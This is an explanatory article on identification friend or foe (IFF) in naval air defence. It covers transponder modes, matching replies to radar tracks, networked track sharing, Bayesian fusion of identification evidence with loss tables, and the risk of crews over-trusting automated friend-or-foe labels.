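# Automated friend-or-foe identification in air defence and operators' over-trust in it

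## How an air-defence crew tells friend from foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that armed forces use to recognise their own aircraft and ships. An interrogator on a warship, a fighter or a missile battery sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns a coded reply. A ship's combat system (the computers that connect its sensors to its weapons) combines the reply with radar and other evidence and gives each object in the air a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. Officers rely partly on that label when they decide whether to fire, and accident investigators and psychologists have asked for decades whether officers accept it too readily.

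A warship's radar might show an aircraft 40 nautical miles away, closing at 480 knots. It would be overhead in five minutes, and an attacker with missiles could release them well before that. If the crew hold fire on an attacker, they may lose the ship, but if they fire on an airliner or a fighter from their own carrier, they kill people they had no reason to harm. Armed forces call a mistaken attack on their own or allied side fratricide. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, attributed 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to fratricide, though that figure covers all combat, not just air defence.

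A crew that demands more proof before firing will spare more friends but let through more attackers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), which was US doctrine until a new edition replaced it in 2023, leaves the balance to the commander. Under that doctrine, a commander facing many aircraft and cruise missiles at once, perhaps armed with weapons of mass destruction, may have to accept weaker identification and a higher risk of fratricide, because a single attacker that gets through could do so much damage.

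### From challenge to displayed reply

Ordinary radar, called primary radar, sends out a pulse and detects the echo. Each echo gives an object's range and bearing, and the system uses a series of echoes to build a track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion. A simple echo does not show whose aircraft it is. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an old US Navy textbook, says that friends and enemies alike appear on the radar scope "only as spots of light".

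Identification friend or foe (IFF) works alongside the radar. *Radar System Interfacing*, a chapter of a US Navy manual for electronics technicians, divides the exchange into challenge, reply and recognition. The interrogator has a small directional antenna that sits on the search radar's antenna or turns in step with it, so that both point at the same aircraft at nearly the same moment. It transmits a pattern of pulses, in the older modes a pair, and the spacing between them determines which kind of reply the transponder will give. The transponder decodes the pattern and answers automatically, in all directions and on a different frequency. A common pairing is 1030 megahertz for the challenge and 1090 for the reply. Because the transponder transmits its own signal, the challenge only has to travel one way, and the interrogator needs only one or two kilowatts of peak power.

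The ship's interrogator measures the time between challenge and reply. It subtracts a short fixed delay inside the transponder and calculates the range from the remaining time, which is about half a millisecond for the aircraft at 40 nautical miles. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The equipment then marks the reply at that position on the display. On the older screens that the manual describes, a friend appears as a dashed line just beyond the radar blip. The blip and the dashed line come from separate signals, so the system or the operator has to match them and can make mistakes.

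### What the modes establish

A mode is a type of challenge and its matching reply. The military shares some modes with air traffic control, and a reply in a shared mode has quite different value as evidence from a reply in an encrypted mode.

| Mode | Users | What the reply carries | What a crew can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Military | A four-digit unit code, which ground crews set on fighters before take-off | Probably a military aircraft, if the code is right and belongs to this track |
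| 3/A | Military and civil | A four-digit code that an air traffic controller assigns and the pilot enters | The code in use for air traffic control; nothing certain about nationality |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude from the aircraft's barometric altimeter, in 100-foot steps | Height, and over several replies whether the aircraft is climbing or descending |
| S | Military and civil | A unique 24-bit address, with further data | Which individual aircraft the transponder reports itself to be |
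| 4 | Military | A timed three-pulse reply that depends on a secret key | Strong evidence of a friend |
| 5 | Military | An encrypted reply in a newer signal format | Strong evidence of a friend, with better security than Mode 4 |

*Modes Of Operation*, from the same Navy manual, explains that the user sets the transponder's code with thumbwheels, and that replies in Modes 1 (a short military mission code), 2, 3/A and C look alike. The interrogator can tell them apart only because it knows which mode it just used for the challenge. If an operator reports a code without its mode, or with the wrong one, the code loses most of its meaning. These codes are also unencrypted, which is why RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, an extract from a radar handbook, calls Mode 4 "the only true method of determining friend or foe".

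That judgement predates Mode 5. Its predecessor, Mode 4, entered service in the 1960s. According to the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, the Pentagon's IFF programme office has stopped generating keys for Mode 4; Collins's parent company, RTX, dates the American change to June 2020. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, describes what Mode 5 adds. Transponders wait a random interval before answering so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. A ship or battery about to fire can also send a last-chance challenge, which the designers call a Lethal Interrogation. Even a transponder in standby replies to it.

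### A valid reply and a missing one

A transponder can answer a Mode 4 or Mode 5 challenge correctly only if it holds the current secret key, which normally only friendly forces have. So a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, provided the system has attached the reply to the right track.

Silence is much harder to interpret. An enemy will not answer, but neither will an airliner, which carries no military transponder. A friendly aircraft may be silent because of battle damage, the wrong key or a switched-off transponder. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001), a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, calls the existing techniques "clearly inadequate" for neutral aircraft and for friends with damaged equipment. The fault may also be on the ship. DOT&E found that the Navy's Aegis combat system could not come online at the start of a large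 joint exercise off the US East Coast in 2013 because the published procedure for initialising its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong. A crew in that position would have received no replies from friendly aircraft. The Navy later corrected the manuals.

A missing reply is some evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, an analysis for the US Defense Department, uses invented figures in which a friend fails to reply 40 percent of the time and a hostile aircraft 90 percent. On those figures, a missing reply is a little over twice as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friend, which justifies a closer look but is weak grounds for firing. Silence hardly helps to tell an enemy from an airliner, because both will almost always fail to reply in the encrypted modes.

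Commanders have long planned for the system's failure. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four US services, still named Mode 4 as the primary means of identifying friends, but it covered what to do when Mode 4 did not work normally. The options included using data links more heavily, prescribing procedures for aircraft returning to their own side, and changing the identification rules.

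### The other clues

The most direct alternative to a transponder reply is a report over a data link. Link 16 is a military radio network that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities. A friendly aircraft on the network regularly broadcasts its own position and identity, and the ship's system can match that report to a radar track. Participants also pass on tracks of other aircraft with the labels they have given them, but these second-hand labels need more caution. Ralston points out that an identity on such a network may come from someone's earlier sighting or electronic interrogation, so when it agrees with the ship's own IFF result, both may rest on the same evidence. In the 2013 exercise, some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, because the services had implemented different versions of the message standard.

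Crews also judge aircraft by whether they follow flight plans and air corridors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this procedural identification, as opposed to positive identification, which relies on IFF, visual recognition or some other physical measurement. Planners set aside routes, heights and times for friendly traffic. A crew may assume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly and, if nothing else identifies it, that an aircraft departing from them is hostile. However, a friendly aircraft that is lost or damaged may also depart from them. In a related method, crews extend the identity of one aircraft to others flying in formation with it, but the Joint Chiefs warn that this raises the risk of both attacking friends and protecting enemies.

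Ships also carry receivers that detect signals from other radars. In the procedure Peri describes, the receiver measures a signal's frequency, pulse width and pulse interval, compares them with a library, and lists the radars that could have sent it, each with a probability. Several types of aircraft may carry the same type of radar, so even a perfect match may not identify the aircraft. Other sensors are designed to recognise an aircraft's type from an infrared image or a detailed radar return.

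The track already shows the aircraft's speed, height and course. A steady climb along an airway fits an airliner, and a fast descent towards the ship fits an attack, but many innocent flights look threatening for a minute or two. Finally, the crew can call the aircraft by radio and ask it to identify itself or turn away. A missing answer is again ambiguous, because the pilot may be on another frequency or may not realise that the call is for him.

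### The labels, and who may order fire

The system, or an operator using it, reduces all this to an identity label. NATO (2005) standardised these labels for its members in an agreement, STANAG 1241, which it has since revised. Six of these labels matter here. A friend is an object that firm evidence places on one's own or an allied side. An assumed friend has behaviour or an origin that fits a friend, but proof is lacking. A neutral object appears to belong to neither side, as an airliner does. An unknown object is one that the crew have evaluated but cannot identify. A suspect is potentially hostile because of its behaviour, origin or characteristics. An object is labelled hostile when the evidence meets the criteria then in force for an enemy.

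Not all systems use this list. Ralston took five labels from a development project for Aegis: friend, unknown-assume friend, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume enemy and hostile. There was no separate label for neutrals, and his analysis counted them as friends. He notes that, in general, only "hostile" would lead directly to an engagement, so an error at that end of the scale is far more serious than a shift between two grades of unknown. Under the American doctrine, the joint force commander approves the criteria for each label and may change them during a campaign.

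On a warship, the labels appear in the combat information centre, where the crew watch the air picture and decide on engagements. *Division Officer Training*, an undated US Navy information sheet that describes an older generation of equipment, lists the people who work there. A tracking supervisor oversees the detector-trackers, who follow the contacts, and an identification operator, who handles their identities. Electronic warfare operators report the radars they intercept. All of them contribute to a picture shown on consoles and, in Aegis ships, on large shared screens. The tactical action officer evaluates this picture and represents the captain in defending the ship. The captain appoints this officer in writing and usually gives him or her authority to release weapons. A weapons coordinator then passes the firing orders to the missile and gun teams.

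Labelling a track and shooting at it require separate permissions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish the authority to assign an identity, the authority to commit (for example, to send a fighter towards the track or aim a missile system at it) and the authority to engage. Senior commanders may delegate each one separately, though a unit commander always keeps the right of self-defence. In practice the steps can merge. Aegis and Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system, can assign identities without human involvement. According to the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, this saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but can also lead to attacks on friends or civilians and to the "inadvertent protection" of an enemy.

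### Terms for trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. An officer shows it if he reads "hostile" on the screen and does not check the altitude, flight plan or civil transponder code. If those clues point to an airliner and he orders fire because of the label, he makes a commission error, which is acting on a wrong output despite contrary evidence. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the automation gave no prompt. For example, an operator might not notice that an aircraft labelled "assumed friend" has left its corridor and turned towards the ship, because he received no alert. A mistaken decision to fire does not by itself prove automation bias, since a crew can weigh all the evidence themselves and still judge it wrongly.

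Misuse means relying on automation more than its performance warrants, and disuse means relying on it less. Misuse can lead a crew to shoot down an airliner. Disuse, such as ignoring a correct warning after a week of false alarms, can lead to the loss of a ship. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, so it can differ between labels on the same screen. A crew might reasonably rely heavily on a "friend" label based on a Mode 5 reply, but hardly at all on a "suspect" label based on the lack of a reply in airspace full of airliners.

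Three mistakes can look like over-trust after an accident. The crew may believe a wrong label. They may assume the equipment behind the label is working when, for instance, the interrogator has stopped sending valid challenges. Or the operator may misread a correct display, taking a climbing aircraft for a descending one. Teaching operators to doubt the computer would help with a wrong label but would do little about a fault that nobody has reason to suspect. It could make matters worse when the display is correct and the operator has misread it.

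## Matching transponder replies to radar tracks

An IFF reply gives the ship a range and a bearing but no track number, so the combat system has to work out which radar track the reply belongs to, a step engineers call association. Encryption does not prevent mistakes in this step, because the system can assign a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft.

Radar tracks are the result of several stages of filtering. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002), an account of the US Navy's programme for coordinating air defence between ships, describes a processor that the Navy added to its SPS-48C radar in the 1980s. With 100 to 200 aircraft in the air and difficult conditions, one turn of the antenna could produce 20 million opportunities for a detection. Successive filters cut these to about 4,000 raw hits, then 1,200, then 900 possible contacts, and finally 140 updates to tracks. Every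 track still contains some error, as does the position that the ship calculates from a transponder reply.

### Predicting, measuring and gating

The radar last detected each aircraft a few seconds before the reply arrived. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers more than half a nautical mile in four seconds, so the software first uses each track's estimated course and speed to update its position to the moment of the reply.

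It then measures how far each predicted position lies from the reply. Plain distance in miles would mislead, because the equipment measures range much better than bearing: its timing is precise, but its beam may be several degrees wide. The software therefore divides each difference by the error it expects in that direction:

d² = (Δr / σr)² + (Δc / σc)²

Δr is the difference in range and Δc is the difference in cross-range (across the line of sight). Each σ is an expected error that combines the uncertainties in the predicted track and the reply. The result, d², is the squared normalised distance.

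Next, the software discards any track whose d² is above a fixed limit, called the gate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gate of 9.21 rejects the correct track in 1 percent of cases. A higher gate would reject the correct track less often but admit more wrong ones. The software then assigns the reply to one of the remaining tracks.

### Two tracks and one reply

This example uses invented numbers but the standard calculation. Two aircraft fly side by side, 40 nautical miles from the ship and 1.5 nautical miles apart, and one reply arrives from between them. The expected error is 0.1 nautical mile in range and 1.0 in cross-range, or about 1.4 degrees of bearing at that distance.

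| | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in range (nautical miles) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Difference in cross-range (nautical miles) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Squared normalised distance, d² | 1² + 0.9² = 1.81 | 1² + 0.6² = 1.36 |
| Relative likelihood, exp(−d²/2) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Probability that this track sent the reply | 44% | 56% |

Both tracks are well inside the gate, which extends about 3 nautical miles to either side. The last row assumes that one of the two aircraft sent the reply and that, beforehand, both were equally likely to have sent it. The resulting probability that B sent it is only about 56%. If the system passes on only its assignment of the reply to B, the screen may show B as a friend, with the same symbol it would use for a lone aircraft whose reply fitted perfectly.

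If the system assigns a friendly aircraft's reply to an attacker's track, the attacker will appear to have replied and the friendly aircraft will not. The crew might then hold fire on the attacker and begin to suspect the friendly aircraft.

More replies help only if their errors are independent. If chance had produced each offset separately, ten replies with the same offsets would raise the odds in favour of B to about 90 to 10. But if the interrogator's antenna is out of line with the radar's, every reply will be displaced in the same direction, and ten replies will carry little more information than one. Treating their errors as independent would then make the match look more certain with each reply without making it more accurate.

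Height can show sooner which track a reply belongs to. Suppose the aircraft also answers in Mode C, and its reported altitude agrees with the radar's height for B but differs from A's by 6,000 feet. If the expected height error is 2,000 feet, A's squared distance rises by 9, to 10.81, while B's stays at 1.36. The odds for B are then better than 99 to 1. *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (Taghavi, Song and colleagues, 2016) uses features in a similar way in its design for a system that identifies objects from intercepted radar signals and tracks. Some of the sensor reports may carry no position, so the software has to match them by attributes such as speed or type of emitter. The simulation contained only one ship, so it could not show how well the method separates two similar objects.

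### Three ways to assign the reply

The simplest rule, nearest neighbour, assigns the reply to the track with the smallest squared distance, which here is B. A more careful version matches all the replies and tracks together, using each reply and track once, so that the total distance is as small as possible. If a second reply arrived that fitted B closely and lay outside A's gate, this version would assign the second to B and the first to A, even though the first is nearer to B.

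Probabilistic data association avoids choosing between the tracks. In its basic form, it shifts both towards the reply, each in proportion to the probability that the reply belongs to it. This works reasonably well for position because a partial correction does limited harm, although two close tracks that keep sharing replies can drift together. Identity is harder to divide, since B either sent the reply or did not. The system could pass the 56 percent to the later stage that combines the clues into a label, but if that stage accepts only "reply" or "no reply", the uncertainty is lost before it reaches an operator.

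A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both possibilities open while it waits for more evidence. Ten ambiguous replies with two candidates each give 1,024 combinations, so the software has to drop the unlikely ones as it goes. According to Peri, the Applied Physics Laboratory was adding a tracker of this kind, which the Naval Research Laboratory had developed, to a simulation that matched intercepted radar signals to tracks. The disadvantage in air defence is that the screen has to show something during the wait. It usually shows the leading hypothesis, and if later replies favour the other one, the friend label moves from B to A. An officer who looked a minute earlier may still be relying on the old label.

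A tutorial from the software company MathWorks, *Tracking Closely Spaced Targets Under Ambiguity*, compares these three approaches on manoeuvring targets. None of them can recover information that the sensors did not collect. With one reply and the errors above, the correct answer is 56 to 44, and the methods differ in how they use it.

### Misleading replies

Unlike the clean reply in the example, real replies have several faults. Engineers have known about these for decades, mostly from civil air traffic control, which uses the same frequencies.

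Garbling happens when two replies overlap in time. In the older modes, the pulses that frame a reply are 20.3 microseconds apart, according to *IFF in SPx Software*, a white paper from the radar company Cambridge Pixel. A radio signal takes that long to travel about 1.6 nautical miles out and back, so replies from two aircraft in the same beam overlap if their ranges differ by less than that. A pulse from one reply can then fill an empty slot in the other and turn a 2 in its code into a 3. The operator may see a wrong code, an altitude that jumps, or no code at all. Aircraft in formation are clearly at risk because they fly close together, which is why Mode 5 uses a random reply delay.

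Fruit consists of transponder replies to another station's challenge. A transponder answers in all directions, so a ship also receives replies triggered by other ships or airports. The bearing is usually right because the antenna is pointing at the aircraft, but the range is meaningless because the ship's equipment times the reply from its own challenge. According to Radartutorial's *SSR system problems*, a teaching page on secondary radar, fruit appeared on older round screens as spiral rows of blips, like a cut orange. Filters remove most of it by comparing successive challenges, since a true reply comes back at nearly the same range each time. If some gets through, the operator sees a brief contact that jumps about. A stray reply could also fall inside the gate of a silent aircraft's track, causing its code to be assigned to that track.

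Reflections from buildings and other large surfaces cause a third kind of error. When the beam sweeps across a building, the challenge can bounce off it to an aircraft in a different direction, and the reply returns by the same route. The equipment then places the aircraft on the bearing of the building, at slightly more than its true range. The operator sees the same code in two places, one of which has no matching radar echo. At sea, a ship's own superstructure or a neighbouring vessel could act as the reflector.

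In *Further Studies of ATCRBS Based on ARTS-III Derived Data*, Cameron (1974) compared recordings from eight American civil radar sites. He rated ordinary reflections as severe at four sites, moderate at two and low at two. At Milwaukee, two surfaces close to the antenna caused most of the false targets. A feature at the site should have suppressed many of these replies, but it did not seem to be working. Overlapping replies were much less of a problem. He saw none at three sites and described them as rare or very rare at three others.

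These ratings cannot be used as error rates for the whole civil network, let alone for a warship. Most of the sites in the later part of the study sent in recordings because they were having trouble, and the equipment is now half a century old. Cameron thought that the civil system was performing well overall and that simple measures could fix most of its faults. One fairly serious problem needed little more than a potentiometer adjustment. He also found that local conditions varied so much that a model calibrated at one site did not work at another, which matters for ships because their surroundings change every day.

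### Replies that stop or linger

A friendly aircraft may stop answering even when its crew and cryptographic keys are not at fault. In a steep turn, its wing or fuselage can block the path between its transponder antenna and the ship. The ship's mast can also block the path on certain bearings. The operator sees steady replies stop, often just as the aircraft makes a manoeuvre that could itself look like part of an attack.

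Too many challenges can have the same effect. A transponder that receives them at a very high rate limits its replies or becomes less sensitive. Nagy (1981) looked for bursts of interrogation strong enough to do this and make controllers lose the track, at the worst of several measured locations in the United States. His analysis included the effect of more than 50 military Mode 4 interrogations on a typical transponder. Friendly aircraft could therefore be harder to identify in a crowded exercise or battle, because every ship and fighter in the area is sending challenges.

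To prevent the display from flickering during such gaps, a system can keep the last reply attached to its track for a while, but the friend symbol may then be based on an old reply. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 4 nautical miles in half a minute. If another aircraft crosses its path in that time and the radar confuses the two, the stored reply may end up attached to the wrong aircraft. The operator cannot tell whether an identification is current unless the display shows the age of the last reply.

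### Tracks that merge, split or swap

Even when the transponder reply is correct, the radar track can be wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of an enemy aircraft that surveillance radar had followed since take-off, so its identity was not in doubt. If it then flies close to a friendly aircraft, the radar may no longer separate the two, and it may lose the track behind mountains. When two echoes reappear, the software must assign the old track number and label to one of them. The operator sees two symbols become one and then two again, and if the software made the wrong assignment, the labels are swapped without any alarm.

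Replies can also merge. Cameron (1973), an earlier report on three of the civil sites, listed insufficient angular resolution among their problems, meaning the equipment could not always separate two aircraft on similar bearings.

Mode 5, the newest military mode, had similar trouble during development. The Navy's test force assessed it in July 2009. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2009, lists false targets, targets swapping track identities, and several incompatibilities with the Aegis system on destroyers. DOT&E called these findings preliminary and did not report how often the swaps occurred.

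A single aircraft can also appear as two. *Practical Issues and Guidelines in Handling Erroneous Secondary Radar Measurements*, a paper on tracking several targets at once, describes cases in which the software fails to combine an aircraft's radar echo with its transponder reply. On a warship's display, this could look like a friendly aircraft with an unidentified one beside it. The paper also describes reflections that produce several transponder contacts for one aircraft, and reports that using only the nearest contact gave the best results.

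### One aircraft seen by several ships

Ships that exchange tracks must also match their own tracks to those of other ships. Lee and colleagues report that in the 1980s ships and aircraft knew their own positions only to within a few miles, and that their rotating radars were often misaligned with true north. A one-degree misalignment shifts the reported position of an aircraft 40 nautical miles away by 0.7 nautical miles. When two ships reported the same aircraft over Link 11, an older data link, it could therefore appear as two tracks with different numbers. An officer might count two raiders where there was one, or hear a report about an aircraft under one number and look for it under the other.

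The solution, called gridlock, is to align every ship's picture with that of one reference ship. The software measures the misalignment by comparing the tracks that two ships share, but it cannot identify those tracks until it has corrected the misalignment. The laboratory's system therefore began by shifting and rotating one ship's whole pattern of tracks until it roughly matched the other's. It then used the shared aircraft to refine the correction continuously, and finally merged each pair of tracks that appeared to be the same aircraft.

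Lee and colleagues say that this system matched at least 98 percent of tracks correctly and made false matches in less than 1 percent of cases. They do not give the number of aircraft, their spacing or the type of exercise, all of which would affect the result. The figures describe matches between ships' tracks and do not measure how well IFF replies were matched to tracks. A false-match rate just under 1 percent, if it applied to each track, could leave one or two false matches among 200 aircraft.

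The radio link also caused duplicate tracks. Across 20 battle group operations, Link 11 was reliably connected only 61 percent of the time on average, and the lost messages led ships to create several tracks for one aircraft. Sending the same data on several frequencies at once raised the average to 97 percent.

### How a wrong match spreads

Ships using the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) exchange individual radar measurements and IFF replies, rather than the finished tracks that ships exchange over Link 11 or Link 16. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability (1995)*, an article from the Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how each ship's processor receives the measurements from every ship, aligns them, and weights them by accuracy to form a composite track. All the processors use the same track numbers and can apply the same identification rules, which an operator on one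 designated ship enters for the whole network.

Shared measurements can make association much easier. In the worked example, the ship could not tell A from B because they were 1.5 nautical miles apart in the direction it measured badly. From a second ship off to one side, the same gap would be a difference in range. If that ship's range error was 0.1 nautical mile, the two aircraft would be 15 standard errors apart instead of 1.5, and it could match the reply to the right aircraft with little doubt. The composite track also continues when one ship's radar loses the aircraft, so there are fewer gaps in which tracks can swap.

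The design could also spread mistakes. If the first ship's reply is the only one available and the software attaches it to B, every ship will probably make the same match, because every processor on the network has the same measurements and uses the same method. If the common rules label a track with a valid reply as a friend, every ship will then show B as a friend. The composite track can also pass through a ship's combat system to Link 11 and Link 16, and so reach units that do not have CEC. An officer who calls another ship to check will hear that it also shows B as a friend, although both ships' labels rest on the same doubtful match.

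A new IFF reply may come through the same system as the earlier one. Thomas (2001) describes a self-defence system for ships that takes its tracks and identities from CEC and also relies on CEC to carry out IFF interrogations. A new reply would help if the aircraft had moved apart, but if they were still close together the software could repeat its error. Operators can, however, use the CEC display to check which sensors are contributing to a track, and so whether its data come from several ships or only one.

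The laboratory's engineers wrote that a rate of false tracks that one ship could tolerate is often too high for a network, so CEC filters them further. In 1994 the Navy tested the system on five ships off Virginia, in dense civil and military traffic and with severe jamming in some trials. The ships independently built identical pictures of tracks and identities. This agreement was an achievement, but the ships could also have agreed on a wrong match.

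### What the public record says about error rates

There appears to be no public figure for how often a naval combat system attaches an IFF reply to the wrong track. Suitable measures exist, but the Navy's scores on them are not public. *Source code for stonesoup.metricgenerator.tracktotruthmetrics*, part of the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, implements a set that dates from 2001. One measure counts how often the track number changes for each real aircraft, with a target of zero, and another gives the largest share of an aircraft's flight that a single track covers.

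The test reports after 2009 are somewhat reassuring but do not fill the gap. DOT&E reported that the Mode 5 components had met their performance thresholds and that the Navy had approved full production in July 2012. The programme office issued new software to address the remaining discrepancies, but that software still needed testing. In the 2013 exercise, American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, and DOT&E found no new Mode 5 deficiencies. It did observe some deficiencies when Aegis and Patriot interrogated aircraft, but put the details in a classified assessment.

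Outsiders therefore cannot tell how reliable a friend label is when aircraft fly close together, and crews can tell only if the Navy shares its own results with them. Wrong matches have happened in service. In 1988, a crew member on USS Vincennes matched a military reply to an airliner, and correlation faults came up again in the inquiry into USS Gettysburg's shootdown of an American fighter in 2024.

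DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, its report for fiscal year 2024, found too little data to judge the versions of CEC on Zumwalt-class destroyers, Ford-class carriers and Aegis ships. Equipment on a supporting unit failed during the Zumwalt test in December 2023, so the testers could not evaluate how CEC distributes data between ships. They ran no operational test of the Aegis version that fiscal year, and the Navy expected to complete one in fiscal year 2026.

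## Combining the evidence into a friend-or-foe label

Once the combat system has attached a transponder reply to a track, or failed to find one, it must combine that result with the other evidence about the aircraft. NATO's standard procedure for this is the Identification Data Combining Process (IDCP), set out in the agreement STANAG 4162. The procedure calculates the probability that the aircraft is friendly, neutral or hostile, then picks the label whose errors would do the least harm on average.

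### Bayes' theorem and a silent aircraft

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(B | D) = P(D | B) × P(B) / Σ P(D | Bj) × P(Bj)

B is a possible identity of the aircraft and D is the evidence. The prior, P(B), is the probability of that identity before anyone has looked at this aircraft. The likelihood, P(D | B), is the probability of the evidence if the aircraft has that identity. The posterior, P(B | D), is the probability of that identity given the evidence. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the identities so that the posteriors add up to 1.

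In this invented example, an aircraft flies towards a warship and gives no valid reply to an encrypted challenge. Of the aircraft in the area, 80 percent are friendly, 15 percent neutral and 5 percent hostile.

| | Friend | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chance of no valid reply | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of the observed approach | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
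| Posterior (rounded) | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

It took both clues to raise the probability that the aircraft is hostile from 5 percent to 67 percent. The silence alone would make neutral the most likely identity, at 63 percent, because airliners never answer encrypted challenges and outnumber attackers three to one here. If the approach were the only clue, there would still be an 88 percent probability that the aircraft is a friend.

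A null result from another sensor can also be evidence. Ralston includes a null result for every sensor in his analysis, and he uses invented figures to show that some are more informative than others. In his example, an observer fails to recognise 40 percent of friendly aircraft and 40 percent of hostile aircraft by eye, so "cannot identify" does not change the odds that an aircraft is hostile. The data network has no identity for 25 percent of friendly aircraft and 75 percent of hostile aircraft, so a missing identity triples those odds.

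### From a sensor's output to a common scale

The likelihoods in the table above are given, but a real system has to derive them from sensors that measure quite different things. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes how the IDCP does this, along with extensions that Bodenmüller's employer, Airbus Defence and Space, has built.

Each source first produces a declaration, such as "valid reply" or "no valid reply". The software may average several attempts before it commits itself, so that one missed reply does not count as silence. It then looks the declaration up in a source probability matrix, which holds the probability of each declaration for each kind of object that the source can distinguish. For an IFF interrogator, which can only tell whether an aircraft has a working transponder and the current key, the matrix might look like this,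 again with invented figures:

| Declaration | Working transponder with current key | No working transponder or wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reply | 0.98 | 0 |
| No valid reply | 0.02 | 1 |

If the declaration is "no valid reply", the software selects the second row, (0.02, 1), which engineers call the likelihood vector. If several sources of the same type have reported on the track, the software multiplies their vectors entry by entry.

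The next step, mapping, translates the result into classes that all the sources share:

P(D | B) = Σ P(D | Ok) × P(Ok | B)

Each Ok is one of the source's own classes, here "working" or "not working", and B is an identity. The values P(Ok | B) come from a second table, the mapping matrix. If 97 percent of friendly aircraft have a working transponder and the current key, the chance of silence from a friend is 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.05. No neutral or hostile aircraft has the key, so the chance of silence from either is 1. The first table gives these chances of silence.

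Keeping the two matrices separate lets engineers adjust one without changing the other. Bodenmüller's design uses different source matrices for confident and doubtful matches between a report and a track, and different mapping matrices when, for example, an enemy is jamming the radar.

The shared classes depend on what the users need. A common set has six classes, separating civil from military aircraft for one's own side, the enemy and non-aligned countries. The classes must not overlap and must cover every possibility. If the designers leave one out, the calculation will divide that class's probability among the others. A system with only "friend" and "hostile" classes would have to treat an airliner as one or the other.

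Once all the evidence is on the same scale, the software multiplies the vectors from the different types of source. It then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the result with the prior and get the posteriors. The IDCP calls the prior the force mix ratio because it describes the expected mix of aircraft in the area.

### How the loss table picks a label

A posterior of 67 percent could justify several labels. The IDCP chooses between them using a loss table, which lists how bad it would be to give each label to each kind of aircraft. The software multiplies each loss by the posterior probability that the aircraft is of that kind, adds up the results for each label, and recommends the label with the lowest total.

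The next table applies invented losses to the silent aircraft. The losses for mislabelling a friend or a neutral stay the same, but in a period of tension the commander sets a higher loss for failing to label an attacker as hostile.

| Label | Loss if friend | Loss if neutral | Loss if hostile: peacetime | Loss if hostile: tension | Expected loss: peacetime | Expected loss: tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
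| Assumed friend | 0 | 5 | 60 | 100 | 40.3 | 67.0 |
| Suspect | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60 | **13.3** | 46.7 |
| Hostile | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | **33.3** |

The system can label the same aircraft a suspect in peacetime and hostile in a period of tension, based on the same evidence and the same posterior. Bodenmüller's design holds a separate loss table for each situation and switches tables when the alert state rises or when an aircraft enters a self-defence zone around the ship. An officer who sees the label change from "suspect" to "hostile" might assume that a sensor has picked up something new, even though only the table has changed.

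Ralston expresses the same choice as a threshold. His system labels an aircraft hostile when the evidence is more than T times as probable from a hostile aircraft as from a friend, where

T = [P(F) / P(H)] × [c(h | F) − c(e | F)] / [c(e | H) − c(h | H)]

P(F) and P(H) are the priors for friend and hostile, c(h | F) is the cost of labelling a friend hostile, and e is the next label down, "unknown-assume enemy". The formula gives the strength of evidence required, which depends on the priors and costs but not on the sensors. The sensors determine how strong the available evidence is.

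With nine friends for every hostile aircraft and Ralston's illustrative costs, the threshold T is 81. His four sensors can produce a ratio as high as 270 when they all agree, but only 13 percent of hostile aircraft would produce one above 81. The system would label another 65 percent "unknown-assume enemy" and 9 percent friends. In return, it would label only 6 friends in 10,000 hostile.

If friends make up 99 percent of the traffic, as Ralston suggests they might after several days of a successful air campaign, T rises to 891. No combination of readings from these sensors reaches that level, so the system would never label anything hostile. On those figures, that policy would do the least harm, even though some attackers would get through.

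### A fault that the system does not know about

The 67 percent figure for the silent aircraft assumes that friends fail to reply only 5 percent of the time. Suppose a fault has raised this to 60 percent. The ship's interrogator might be missing about 59 percent of the replies from working transponders, or only about 41 percent of friends might have loaded the current key.

| | Friend | Neutral | Hostile |
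|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no valid reply, with the fault | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Product with the prior and the approach | 0.144 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Posterior | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

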